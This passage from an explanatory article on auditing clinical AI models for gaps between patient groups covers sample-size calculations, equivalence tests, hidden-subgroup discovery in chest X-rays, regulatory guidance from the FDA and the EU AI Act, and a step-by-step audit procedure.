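Sensitivity depends only on diseased patients, so they set the sample size. To estimate the difference in sensitivity between two groups to within d, with 95% confidence, each group needs about

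n = 2 × 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

diseased patients, where s is the sensitivity. If s is 0.6 and d is 0.05, n is about 740.

The test set in the retinal study held about 99 diseased images from Asian patients, and the model's measured sensitivity on them was 68%, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way. The whole dataset contained only 660 such images, so even using all of them for testing would not have been enough. At that group's prevalence of 16.5%, finding the 740 diseased patients needed would mean screening about 4,500 people.

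The true margin may be wider, because some images probably came from the same person. Suppose most of the 99 images came in pairs, one of each eye, and the model's results for a person's two eyes were correlated at 0.5. The images would then carry about as much information as single images from 66 patients, and the margin would be 11 points.

Certifying that a gap is smaller than 5 points is also harder than estimating it to within 5 points. With 740 diseased patients per group, the 90% interval extends about 4.2 points on either side of the estimate, so the model would pass the equivalence test only if the measured gap were below 0.8 points. Even a model with no true gap would pass only about a quarter of the time.

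The next table gives the numbers needed when sensitivity is near 0.6. Its figures for certificates are for an auditor who wants an 80% chance of passing a model that deserves to pass.

| Aim | Diseased patients per group |
|---|---|
| Estimate one group's sensitivity to within 5 points | 370 |
| Estimate the gap to within 5 points | 740 |
| Certify a gap below 10 points, if the true gap is zero | 410 |
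| Certify a gap below 5 points, if the true gap is zero | 1,640 |
| Certify a gap below 5 points, if the true gap is 2 points | 3,300 |

Auditors can still disclose the limits of an audit that is too small. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting each observed gap alongside the smallest gap that the comparison could reliably detect. In their synthetic data, the error gap between age groups was 11 points and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. The comparison could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more, so the lack of significance offers little reassurance.

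The evidence for a larger gap can also be weaker than the evidence for a smaller one. The gap between racial groups was 27 points, but it was significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases because the smallest racial group had about nine positive cases. The gap between people with and without enough food was 19 points and was significant for all 16 diseases, and the smaller group had about 123 positive cases.

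By the same calculation, an audit of the retinal study with 99 diseased images in each of two groups would reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. It could have missed a gap nearly as large as the 23 points in the full study.

A certificate also depends on the quality of the diagnoses. Including more patients narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct a grading error that is more common in one group.

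### Groups that nobody named

A certificate covers only the groups that the auditor compared. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for other groups on which a model does badly. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart, using 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed patient records. Sensitivity differed little in the usual comparison by sex, at 48% for men and 46% for women.

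They then used software to sort the X-rays into 15 groups with similar visual features and similar scores from the model. The software learned the groups from one set of images, and the researchers measured performance on another set of 22,281. The separate set matters because anyone who searches a set of images for bad results will find some there by chance.

| Groups | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
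| From patient and image records | 39–60% | 0.82–0.88 |
| Found by the software | 10–98% | 0.67–0.89 |

The model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts in one of the new groups, which contained a high proportion of men with a high body mass index. An audit by sex alone would not have shown this.

But the method itself produces part of the contrast in the table. The software used the model's own scores to form the groups, so some groups consist mainly of images with high scores. The model flags nearly everyone in these groups, so its sensitivity there is bound to be high. The group with a sensitivity of 98% had a specificity of only 2%. It also had the lowest AUC, as one would expect when the scores are too similar to rank the images well. The range in sensitivity from 10% to 98% therefore doesn't show an 88-point gap between people with recognizably different characteristics.

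Some of the groups had a recognizable characteristic. One group with poor accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that group, and its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They had pacemaker annotations for only 200 test images, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Other groups had no clear explanation. Two of them had similar records, yet the model's sensitivity differed between them by 24 points.

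An auditor can treat each discovered group as a hypothesis. Attribution maps may help a radiologist see what the images in an unnamed group have in common. If the radiologist suspects pacemakers, the auditor can collect new images with and without them and test whether the model's error rates differ between the two sets. Bissoto and colleagues add that a hospital can act before it has an explanation, by sending patients in a group where the model performs poorly to a specialist instead of relying on the model.

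### How long and for whom a certificate holds

A certificate applies only to patients like those the auditor sampled, during the sampling period. It also applies to only one version of the model, one threshold, one image-processing method and one diagnostic standard. A new scanner or a revised definition of the disease can create a gap between groups even if the model stays the same.

Geography limits a certificate in the same way. In the skin-disease study by Schrouff and colleagues, a certificate based on the US patients could have been valid but would have been useless to a Colombian clinic, where the gap between age groups was far larger.

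An auditor has no formula for how many months a certificate should last, but can list the changes that would end it, such as retraining, a new threshold or a new source of patients, and set a date for a new test in case something changes unnoticed. If monitoring after deployment raises an alarm, the auditor can test sooner, but the absence of an alarm doesn't justify extending the certificate.

Repeated testing makes a false certificate more likely. Suppose a model's gap is exactly at the tolerance, and an auditor tests it every month on new patients, with a 5% chance of wrongly certifying it each time. The chance of at least one false certificate within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A developer who could choose which month's result to report could therefore often present a false certificate. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tolerance-based tests for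 auditors who collect results over time and can query a model only a limited number of times. A simpler safeguard is to set the test dates in advance and publish every result.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that use AI. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on January 7, 2025, includes strategies for transparency and bias. One is to collect evidence to "evaluate whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups" similarly, with race, ethnicity, sex and age as examples. This requires results for each group, which an attribution map doesn't provide. The word "similarly" doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable.

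The document is not binding, and the word "should" in it indicates a recommendation. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed the final version among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a separate document on planned changes to AI devices, is already final, and its current version dates from August 2025. Such changes are also a natural time to repeat a test of the gap.

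The European Union's AI Act addresses both fairness and transparency in its requirements for high-risk AI, according to Popoola and Sheppard. Those requirements had not yet taken effect in early December 2026. Bissoto and colleagues summarize the parts most relevant to medical AI. Article 13 requires that users can interpret a system's output correctly and use it appropriately. Other articles cover data quality (Article 10), human oversight (Article 14), robustness (Article 15) and monitoring after sale (Article 72).

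A manufacturer could help doctors understand each of a model's predictions without finding out whether the model misses disease more often in one group. Evidence about explanations therefore can't replace evidence about subgroup performance, even where a regulator wants both.

Public information about subgroups is scarce. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices in which fewer than 4% of the devices came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with information on age groups. Hospitals that want to know how a device performs for their own patients will often have to test it themselves.

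### An order of work

Popoola and Sheppard propose a six-step audit that begins with gaps in outcomes and then compares explanations between groups. Later steps repeat the comparison on newer data and test whether people from the affected groups understand the explanations. An auditor whose main concern is missed disease could keep that starting point, but would also need a sample-size calculation and a test that can certify a limit. The work could proceed in this order:

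1. Write down the claim to be tested. It should name the model version, the threshold, the population, the groups, the performance measure, the tolerance and the error probability. The measure should match the decision. Roy and colleagues recommend missed cases for a sepsis alarm, but calibration for a mortality risk that doctors read as a probability.
2. Calculate how many diseased and healthy patients each group needs. Recruit extra patients from small groups, and check the diagnoses to the same standard in every group.
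3. Run the model on all of these patients and count its errors in each group. Use an equivalence test to look for a small gap and a violation test to look for a large one. If neither gives a clear result, report the gap as undecided, along with the smallest gap the audit could have detected.
4. Search part of the data for groups that nobody named, and confirm any finding on patients who played no part in the search.
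5. Examine the explanations, starting with the missed cases and false alarms in the groups with the largest gaps. Compare patients at the same stage of disease, and keep the contributions in their original units where possible. Include a network with random weights as a control.
6. Test each suspected cause by changing it. Cover the object, edit the input, or collect images in which the suspected feature is equally common in every group.
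7. Correct the model or its threshold, then repeat the error count on new patients. More similar maps are not evidence that the gap has closed.
8. Issue the result with its population, its date and the changes that would end it.

Explanations belong mainly in step 5, between measuring a gap and testing its cause. They are also worth checking when no gap appears, because a shortcut the model uses for every group could fail at another hospital. If the true diagnoses will take months to arrive, an auditor can look at explanations earlier. A suspicious map is a reason to collect diagnoses sooner, but the auditor still needs them if the map looks ordinary.

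For the retinal model, the auditor would begin step 5 with the roughly 120 diseased images from Caucasian patients that the model missed. If the maps mark the lesions but the scores fall just below the threshold, the auditor could test a lower threshold and count the extra false alarms. If the maps mark blood vessels or reflections instead, the auditor could cover those areas and see whether the scores change.
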